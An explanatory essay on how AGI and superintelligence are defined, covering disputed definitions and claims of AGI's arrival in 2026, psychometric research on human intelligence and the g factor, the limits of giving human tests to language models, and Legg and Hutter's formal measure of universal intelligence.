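# Defining AGI and superintelligence, and the difficulty of recognising their arrival

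## What the terms mean and how definitions can fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive domains. Companies raise money on the promise of both, forecasters predict when they will arrive, and campaigners want laws about them. But researchers do not agree on which people to compare AI with, which tasks to include, or how large the margin must be.

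In September 2026, just after OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Academics who spoke to the Australian Computer Society's magazine for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) doubted that it had, and one of them, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, said that no definition was stable enough to judge the claim against. No test could settle the matter either. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society reviewed the tests researchers had proposed over the decades and found that none was generally accepted. It also noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

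### Where the words come from

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind". This view is about what a machine is, regardless of what it can do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rejects strong AI as a criterion for AGI because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine has attributes such as consciousness.

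People have set very different standards for "human-level AI", although the term sounds more practical. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions, including those of the computer scientist Nils Nilsson and the philosopher David Chalmers. Nilsson held in 2005 that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Chalmers, in 2010, asked only for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Nilsson's standard is considerably higher, because no average human can do surgery, plumbing and patent law.

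Two people coined the term "artificial general intelligence" independently. Mark Gubrud used it first, in a 1997 article on military technologies, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in running a factory or planning a battle. He added that they need not be conscious. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a 2007 book but gave it a different meaning. They wanted the machine to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and even, on the book's first page, its own thoughts, worries and feelings.

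Few people minded at the time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled in a 2026 essay on the term that the word "general" served mainly to distinguish it from the narrow systems of the day, which read postal codes or filtered spam.

The idea of a machine beyond the human level is older. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design still better ones. Much of the later writing on superintelligence draws on this argument, which Ziua News retold for Romanian readers in *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026).

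### Constructs, procedures and benchmarks

Intelligence is a construct, meaning a property that researchers infer from performance rather than observe directly. Physical fitness is another example. A doctor judges it from a resting pulse, a timed run and a breathing test, and a swimmer may do better than a sprinter on one of these but worse on another.

To settle an argument about whether a construct applies, people need an operational definition, one that names the procedure for deciding. For example, statistical offices count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. Economists complain that this leaves out people who have given up looking, but two clerks who apply it to the same survey answers will get the same number. Turing did something similar in 1950 when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with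 a game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that developers use to compare AI systems. It becomes an operational definition of AGI only if someone says beforehand that a given score would count as AGI. When Astra did well on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, saw "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

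Most definitions of AGI are far from specific enough to test a system against. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Johnson raised much the same questions about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", and also asked about tools and memory. The answers greatly affect which systems qualify. Burnell and colleagues would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, arguing that real-world tasks call for knowledge that people usually gain through education. The same system would presumably face a lower bar if compared with a sample of all adults, and a higher one if compared with a panel of specialists.

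### Ambiguity, vagueness and contested words

Sometimes an author carelessly leaves something out of a definition, and adding it is enough. Often the problem is the word itself, and the fix depends on the kind of problem.

A fair amount of the argument over AGI arises because people use the term in different senses. A British and an American drinker who argue over whether a glass holds a pint may both be right for the same reason, since a British pint is 568 millilitres and an American one 473. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models. He meant generality alone, since those models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, means efficiency at acquiring new skills, so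 no amount of success on familiar tasks would satisfy him. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also requires a body, because the machine must walk into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee. Aguilera Briones says that three well-known measuring schemes estimate different things: "They are three quantities." The remedy is to distinguish the senses and say each time which one is meant.

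Even an agreed definition can be vague. People can agree on what "adult" means and still find no day on which a child becomes one. Legislators therefore set different age limits for different purposes, such as eighteen for voting and twenty-one for buying alcohol in the United States. Similarly, if everyone adopted OpenAI's definition of AGI, "most" economically valuable work could still mean just over half of all tasks, nine-tenths of them, or the tasks that earn half of all wages. Brockman's own wording is also vague. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported that he announced the new era but left people free to credit Astra, its predecessor or its successor. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a loose everyday concept with a sharper one that suits a purpose, and Aguilera Briones recommends treating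 AGI in that spirit. The resulting line will be somewhat arbitrary, which does no harm as long as nobody mistakes it for a discovery.

Some disputes remain after both repairs. Suppose a woman dies and her children disagree about how to divide the estate fairly. One wants equal shares, one thinks the poorest should get most, and one wants more for having nursed her for six years. They all know what "fair" means, and neither a dictionary nor a cut-off will help them, because each wants to call a different principle fair. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts essentially contested. People use such a word to praise something that has several parts, and they weigh those parts differently. New cases can reopen the question of what the word means, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word.

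"Intelligence" fits much of this. Johnson objects to OpenAI's charter because "economically valuable" ranks productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. An economist could tell her which work commands high wages, but that would not answer her objection. Aguilera Briones also points out that whoever sets the definition decides when a company can say "we have arrived", and that valuations and regulation may change as a result. In Musser's account, the field used to redraw the boundary of intelligence after each advance, in chess and then in Go, to keep machines outside it, while the leading laboratories now try to remove it.

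AGI fits Gallie's account only partly. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a common exemplar, an original model whose merits they all claim to carry on, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that he expects a truly intelligent system to be much more compact than a person and to learn better from far less reading. That makes the human mind look more like a milestone than a model. It seems safer to say that disputes about AGI are partly about values. The remedy for that part is to admit it and argue about the values directly. A public body that needs a threshold anyway will have to choose one and defend it, because further test results will not settle the choice.

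Making definitions more precise can worsen a disagreement. If two parties use "AGI" in different senses and each sets an exact threshold, they will have two precise definitions under one name and will talk past each other more confidently. Distinguishing the senses also won't satisfy people who each want the word for their own sense. If OpenAI agreed to call its target "economic AGI", both its critics and its investors would notice that it had given up the unqualified term.

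A rough way to tell the faults apart is to set the disputed term aside and see what disagreement remains. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, both sides largely agreed, by Aguilera Briones's account, on what the model had done, but they disagreed over whether that justified the claim. If the two sides in such a dispute also agree on how much the abilities matter, they disagree only about the word. If they don't, they have a real disagreement, but no benchmark will settle it.

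### A destination that blurs on approach

For most of its history the term worked well enough despite all this. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares it to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area, a destination that is clear enough to steer by from far away but too vague close up. A driver leaving Chicago can head west for two thousand miles without knowing whether the trip ends in San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose, but needs to know which one for every turn in the last hour. The destination is equally vague throughout, but the vagueness starts to matter when the remaining distance is no longer much larger than the distance between the possible endpoints.

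The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly told TRT World that differences between definitions hardly mattered while AGI was far off, but that as it gets closer, "details of the terrain come into view". Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" and thinks that today's best systems are already inside it, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'. She says the cloud is so wide because AI systems have a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Had machine abilities risen evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, a system may meet one definition years before it meets the next.

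A vague term becomes less helpful as the thing it describes gets nearer, but people can disagree about it at any distance, so disagreement over AGI doesn't show that AGI is close. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it does. The post compares AGI to a holiday in New York, where travellers start to argue over which theatre and which seats only when they are nearly there. A commenter replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like. In 1976, when no machine was near anyone's threshold for AGI, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was already arguing that intelligence is a meaningless concept until someone specifies a domain.

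Irving's comparison also assumes that the possible endpoints lie in roughly the same direction. Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues give reasons to doubt this in a position paper for a machine-learning conference. They want their field to stop treating AGI as its guiding goal, and they describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. First, the term is ambiguous, so people who use it can wrongly believe they share an aim. Second, an unspecified aim leads to poor experiments, because researchers who have not said what result would count against a claim can read almost any result in its favour. Third, people mistake choices about values for technical ones. Fourth, luck and incentives determine the goals, as when researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks that reveal little about performance in use. Fifth, researchers leave "generality" unexamined, although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues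 count eight meanings of it in the field, including variety of tasks, variety of data, and success on material absent from training. Sixth, the communities that will live with the systems and the disciplines that study intelligence get little say.

They call for many specific goals instead of a single one, and for more people to take part in setting them. They also consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough. They grant that Morris and colleagues avoid at least the first trap by separating disagreements about goals from those about predictions and risks, and they do not rule out further improvement. But they answer that people like AGI as a goal because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the words "intelligence" and "generality" will keep generating hype however carefully anyone defines them.

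The critics' argument is persuasive as advice on planning research. A funder whose only stated target is "AGI" cannot tell whether a project has made progress, and some versions of AGI require different work from the start, as Bach's compact learner and a system trained on most of the Internet do. The critics are less convincing on how much of the damage comes from the term. They acknowledge that benchmark chasing and loose experiments are common throughout machine learning, and they support their claim that AGI talk makes these problems worse with examples and argument, but no measurement. If the field insists on an overarching goal, they would accept the support and benefit of human beings, which is at least as contested as AGI. Their case also does not affect the term's other uses. A person warning that machines able to do most human work would upset society needs only a rough definition,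 just as Irving's driver needs only a rough direction until he gets close.

Toner, who does want people to drop the word in conversation too, suggests naming the specific change they mean. Her candidates include AI that fully automates AI research, AI that could keep itself running without people, and AI that deserves moral consideration, any of which might come years before the others. To check another of her milestones, AI "as adaptable as humans", somebody would first have to measure how adaptable humans are. She would keep "superintelligence" for the more distant future, which is still far enough away for a single term to pick out. That distance may not last. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported that Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had also arrived, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun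 mocked the claim.

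## What is known about human intelligence and how it is measured

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, so they depend on what psychologists can measure in people. Psychologists have never agreed on what human intelligence is. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen prominent theorists to define it and got about two dozen definitions. Psychologists agree far more about the patterns in people's scores on mental tests.

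### The g factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. People with large vocabularies, for example, are on average better than most at mentally rotating shapes and remembering strings of digits. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904 from schoolchildren's grades, and other researchers have since found it in many cultures and populations, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of this size allows many exceptions, such as people with poor vocabularies who are good at rotating shapes.

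Spearman explained the pattern with a single factor, g. In the simplest version, a person's standing on a test equals their g multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus something specific to that test. If g is all that the tests share, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, a puzzle test 0.7 and a digit-memory test 0.6. Vocabulary and puzzles will then correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and memory at 0.48, and puzzles and memory at 0.42.

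Factor analysis calculates the loadings from the correlations. In this example, the square of the vocabulary test's loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which means that g accounts for 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores. The average across the three tests is about 50%, which is realistic. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% for real sets of tests, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60%.

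A researcher with only three positively correlated tests can almost always find loadings that fit a one-factor model, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. With many tests, the model usually fails to fit. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more strongly than their g loadings predict, because both also depend on knowing words.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory deals with this by arranging abilities in three levels. Its name comes from the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, and Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of more than 460 data sets supplied much of the evidence. At the bottom are narrow abilities, such as reasoning with quantities. In the middle are about 16 broad abilities, including:

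- fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems
- comprehension-knowledge, which vocabulary tests measure
- short-term memory
- visual processing
- processing speed.

In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, the general factor, g, sits at the top of a hierarchy and summarises the correlations among the broad abilities below it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later based an AGI score on this theory.

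The divisions in the middle are not always clear. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which reading and writing ability correlated at 0.91 with specialised knowledge, which makes it hard to call them two abilities. Horn himself never accepted g, but it is very stable as a statistic. Krakauer reports that the g factors from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

### What causes the correlations

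Psychologists disagree about what, if anything, g is. It could be a common cause of people's scores on different tests, or only a summary of those scores. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the two views with thermometers and economic indexes. Several cheap thermometers roughly agree because the temperature causes all their readings. A price index also moves with the prices of bread, rent and petrol, but it only summarises them and doesn't cause them.

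On the common-cause view, g is a single property that affects scores on many different tests, much as temperature affects the readings of many thermometers. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy, and later candidates include the brain's processing speed and a particular network of brain regions. The view's main weakness is that, after a century of research, there is still no agreement on which candidate is right.

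On another view, tests correlate because they require some of the same basic processes. Godfrey Thomson proposed this in 1916, and Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed it in 2016 as process overlap theory. For example, mental arithmetic and following a long sentence both require a person to hold something in mind while working on something else. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they should require few processes. They added that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, although the two tasks clearly overlap. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

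Han van der Maas and other colleagues had offered a third explanation, mutualism, in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006). They suggested that abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out more new words from context. Their equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

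dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ, which depends on the person's genes and environment, is the level it would reach without help from other abilities. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i grow. The first term makes each ability grow quickly and then level off, and the second adds the help from the others. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus that help, or xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

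Suppose there are only two abilities, each adds a quarter of its own level to the other, and their limits vary equally but independently from person to person. Their final levels then correlate at 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²), or about 0.47. This is within the range of correlations between real tests, although the model contains no common cause.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* compared mutualism directly with its rivals, using data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a common-cause model. This is good evidence for mutualism, but it covers only two abilities, at ages when much of their growth is over. Gilles Gignac has also argued that g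 is stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism should make the correlations between abilities build up through childhood. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

All three explanations may be partly true. If there is a common cause, engineers could in principle look for it and build a machine that has it. If there is only overlap or mutual help, "general intelligence" is a summary of many abilities, and no single ingredient would make a machine generally intelligent.

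### Gardner's and Sternberg's broader theories

Some psychologists think intelligence tests cover too narrow a range of mental abilities. In 1983 Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, one for understanding other people, and one for understanding oneself. He later added an eighth for recognising plants, animals and other natural things. If these intelligences are separate, people's scores on them should be largely unrelated.

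In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Howard Gardner's eight proposed intelligences. The tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding others had substantial g loadings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these intelligences are separate. The tests of music, bodily skill and self-knowledge had lower loadings. Gardner objected that such tests rely too much on language and logic, but his objection leaves it unclear what evidence would count against his theory.

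In 1985, Sternberg divided intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. Some of his tests of practical intelligence describe a problem at work and compare a person's answer with those of people who are successful in that job. He reported that the scores predicted performance at work and correlated only weakly with IQ. When Linda Gottfredson reviewed the evidence in 2003, she found few studies, mostly of small and selected groups. Selection matters because IQ varies less among business managers than among all adults, which makes its correlation with anything else look weaker. Sternberg's team later reported that creative and practical tests improved predictions of American students' first-year grades. Such tests may well add useful information, but saying that they measure separate intelligences is a much stronger claim.

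Both men have a point about what the usual tests omit. A definition of AGI based on Gardner's theory would require a machine to control a body and understand people, while one based on conventional IQ tests could leave out the body.

### What psychologists consider settled

In 1994 *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and social class in America, caused a bitter public dispute. The American Psychological Association appointed eleven experts, chaired by Ulric Neisser, to set out what was known about intelligence. Their 1996 report, *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns*, treated several findings as settled. IQ scores are fairly stable as people grow up, correlate at about 0.5 with school grades, and predict performance at work less well. Genetic differences account for roughly 45% of the variation in IQ scores in childhood and 75% by late adolescence. Average scores had also been rising by about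 three points a decade.

The experts could not say how genes affect intelligence, why scores were rising, or what caused the differences in average scores between American ethnic groups. They also wrote that standard tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, practical sense or social sensitivity, and that little was known about these abilities.

IQ scores have stopped rising or begun to fall in several rich countries. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that both the rise and the fall appeared between brothers in the same families, which points to environmental causes. The same year, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points. Also in 2018, geneticists who studied some 270,000 people found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence, but these and many weaker genetic signals together predicted only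 about 5% of the variation in scores. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the standard estimate of the correlation between mental ability and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31, because earlier researchers had adjusted their figures upward too much.

This work has produced no agreed definition of intelligence or explanation of g. Someone who says a machine has reached "human level" can therefore cite well-established test scores, but no established account of what those scores measure.

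### IQ as a rank

The first IQ scores were ratios. An eight-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had a mental age of twelve and an IQ of 12/8 × 100, or 150. The ratio made no sense for adults, since a forty-year-old with an IQ of 200 would have to perform like an eighty-year-old. In 1939 David Wechsler published an adult test with a different kind of score, and the major tests now follow his method.

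The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large sample of people and ranks the results within each age group. It then converts the ranks to scores that form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. A person with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84% of people of the same age, and a person with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98%. On a perfect bell curve, about 1 person in 31,600 would score 160 or more. About 1 in 8.3 billion would score 195 or more, which is roughly one person in the world's population, so one would expect fewer than one living person to score higher than that.

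Most samples are too small to support even a score of 160. The fourth edition of Wechsler's adult test used a sample of 2,200 people and had a maximum score of 160. The sample would have to be about fourteen times larger to include, on average, one person at that level. Scores near the top therefore depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on comparisons with real people.

An IQ is a rank, not a measure of how much intelligence a person has. A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with 70, just as the winner of a marathon is not twice as fast as the runner who comes second. No point on the scale corresponds to having no intelligence. If everyone in the population improved by the same amount, the average would still be 100 after the test's publisher drew up new norms.

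"Twice as intelligent" and "IQ 1,000" therefore have no meaning on this scale. A score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, only one person would score that high in a population whose size is a 784-digit number, so there is no one to compare such a score with.

Performance on a particular task can be a real quantity. One person may remember twice as many digits as another, or solve a problem in half the time. Some statistical methods place people and questions on a common scale of ability and difficulty, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, is also a quantity, so even if it is called a model's IQ, it lacks the ranking among people that gives an IQ its meaning.

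### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists met a similar problem long before language models, when they gave a test designed for one group of people to another. Two pupils who are equally good at arithmetic will do equally well on a page of sums. But if one of them began learning English last year, that pupil will do worse on long word problems, because these also test English.

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write this as F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ), where X is the score and ξ is the level of the trait. Researchers can check this by running a factor analysis on each group. If the same questions have clearly different loadings, the scores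 are not comparable. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a machine a human test without checking for invariance to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Most of the direct evidence comes from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Florian Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models, which tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also did not form the five groups that human answers form. Sühr and colleagues explain that such a model can still seem to have an ordinary personality because the questionnaire reverse-scores many questions. A model that gives the same answer every time therefore ends up near the middle of the scale,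 where the human averages also lie. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and found that the scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks.

Intelligence tests avoid some of these problems because their questions have right answers, and agreeing with everything earns no marks. But a machine may get the right answer in a way that changes what the question measures. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and their scores give a little evidence of how well they reason, because reasoning also uses short-term memory. A language model can copy hundreds of digits from the text it is given, so its score gives almost no evidence of how well it reasons. A puzzle that tests reasoning in a person may test recall in a model whose training data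 included the solution.

Burnell and colleagues, in their 2026 framework for measuring progress toward AGI, accept that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines and that machines probably have cognitive processes that people lack. They propose testing machines on human abilities anyway, because they care about what a system can accomplish rather than how. This is fair as long as the claim covers only the tested tasks. A company that wants its invoices sorted can test a system on invoices and ignore measurement invariance, which is whether a test measures the same ability in machines as in people. But a claim of *general* intelligence also covers untested tasks, and inferring performance on those from the test score needs support.

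### Factor analyses of AI models

Several teams have run factor analyses on language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues were the first, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Ilić and Gignac followed with a much larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and a 2026 paper by Krakauer reported similar analyses of newer models.

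| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, by a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, by one component |

The three single-factor figures are well above the human range. Krakauer's is slightly inflated because his method also counts some of the variation specific to each test. The 2023 analysis separated three factors: reasoning, comprehension and text prediction. Models given extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at prediction. However, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as expected with so few systems.

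Ilić and Gignac did not find the human arrangement of abilities in language models. They chose tests for four of the broad abilities in CHC theory and expected to find all four, but the statistical model gave impossible results. They instead used a model with a general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge and reading. None of the tests covered visual processing, short-term memory or speed, so the general factor may look large partly because the tests were so alike. They also left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or accumulated knowledge and skill.

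Test scores correlate less strongly in people than in models, partly because human scores are noisier: people get tired and misread questions. Human tests have a reliability of perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, against about 0.97 for the models' tests. The standard correction for this raises the average human correlation from about 0.47 to 0.61, but the models' correlation only from 0.73 to 0.75. On these rough figures, noise accounts for about half the gap.

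A more serious problem is that the models differ greatly in size and age. In a primary school, pupils with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabularies both grow with age. A factor analysis of shoe sizes and test scores across the whole school would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor across language models is largely a stand-in for their size. When he included size separately in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. Krakauer removed the effect of release date instead, and his main component fell from 90% to 77%, so date explains part of the pattern but far from all of it.

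Models' scores on different tests can also rise and fall together without a shared underlying ability like the one some psychologists propose in people. Companies train models on much of the same Internet text, tune them for well-known benchmarks and may release only those that do well. Many models are near-copies of one another, which is why Ilić and Gignac cut their original list of 3,862 to 591.

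The pattern may also be changing. Krakauer's main component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason step by step arrived. He thinks models are becoming more specialised, but the last group contained only four models, so the fall may be due to which ones he happened to include.

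Even a large and real general factor would not show that machines had reached human level. The factor describes how systems differ from one another, so adding ten points to every model's score on every test would leave it unchanged. Ilić and Gignac mention a proposal to use "AGI" for the positive correlations between test scores. Under that definition, quite weak models could have AGI.

A related limit of human g is that it doesn't reflect abilities that nearly all adults share. Test designers leave out questions that nearly every adult gets right, because those questions don't distinguish one person from another. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described Teslas that braked unexpectedly at one spot on a highway, where a billboard showed a police officer holding up a stop sign. Almost any driver would know that a picture of a stop sign is not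 an order to stop, so IQ tests don't include questions about it.

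## Formal definitions of intelligence for any agent

An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, and a test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to define intelligence without mentioning people, using a formula that would apply to a person, a fly or a chess program.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known formula in *Universal Intelligence*. They reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

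An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to what an agent does. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game where a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is the money for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

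An agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
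- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler. An agent that has seen only part of its environment faces the same kind of choice, and because simpler environments have more weight, agents that choose the simpler explanation do better on average.

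Specialised agents score badly on this measure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, excels only at chess, an environment that takes a fairly long program to describe and so carries little weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one, because this method works at least a little in a great many environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

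Nobody knows how people would score on this scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. The formula also has no threshold for AGI, so anyone using it to decide whether AGI had arrived would have to add one.

They would also have to estimate the score, because nobody can calculate it exactly. To find K for an environment, one must show that no shorter program describes it, which means running the shorter programs to see what they do. Some never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for identifying which ones.

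Legg and Hutter accept this because they think a definition need not be a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all and so counted as random. They think it is better to define the ideal and then look for better tests of it. This is a reasonable defence of the formula as theory, but it gives up the main advantage of an operational definition, which is that two people who apply it get the same answer. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a practical version, which runs an agent on a random sample of environments and averages its rewards. Generating the sample requires choosing a programming language, and that choice matters a great deal.

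### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A command that takes one line in one programming language may take fifty in another. The formula therefore uses program lengths for one particular universal computer, called the reference machine.

Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and agent B earns the reverse. On one machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 1 bit and 2 bits long, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25. On another machine the lengths are swapped, so A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.5.

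Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity K by at most that program's length. But a 100-bit translation program can still change the environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. A predictor with a badly chosen machine makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then catches up, whereas an agent may not survive its early mistakes.

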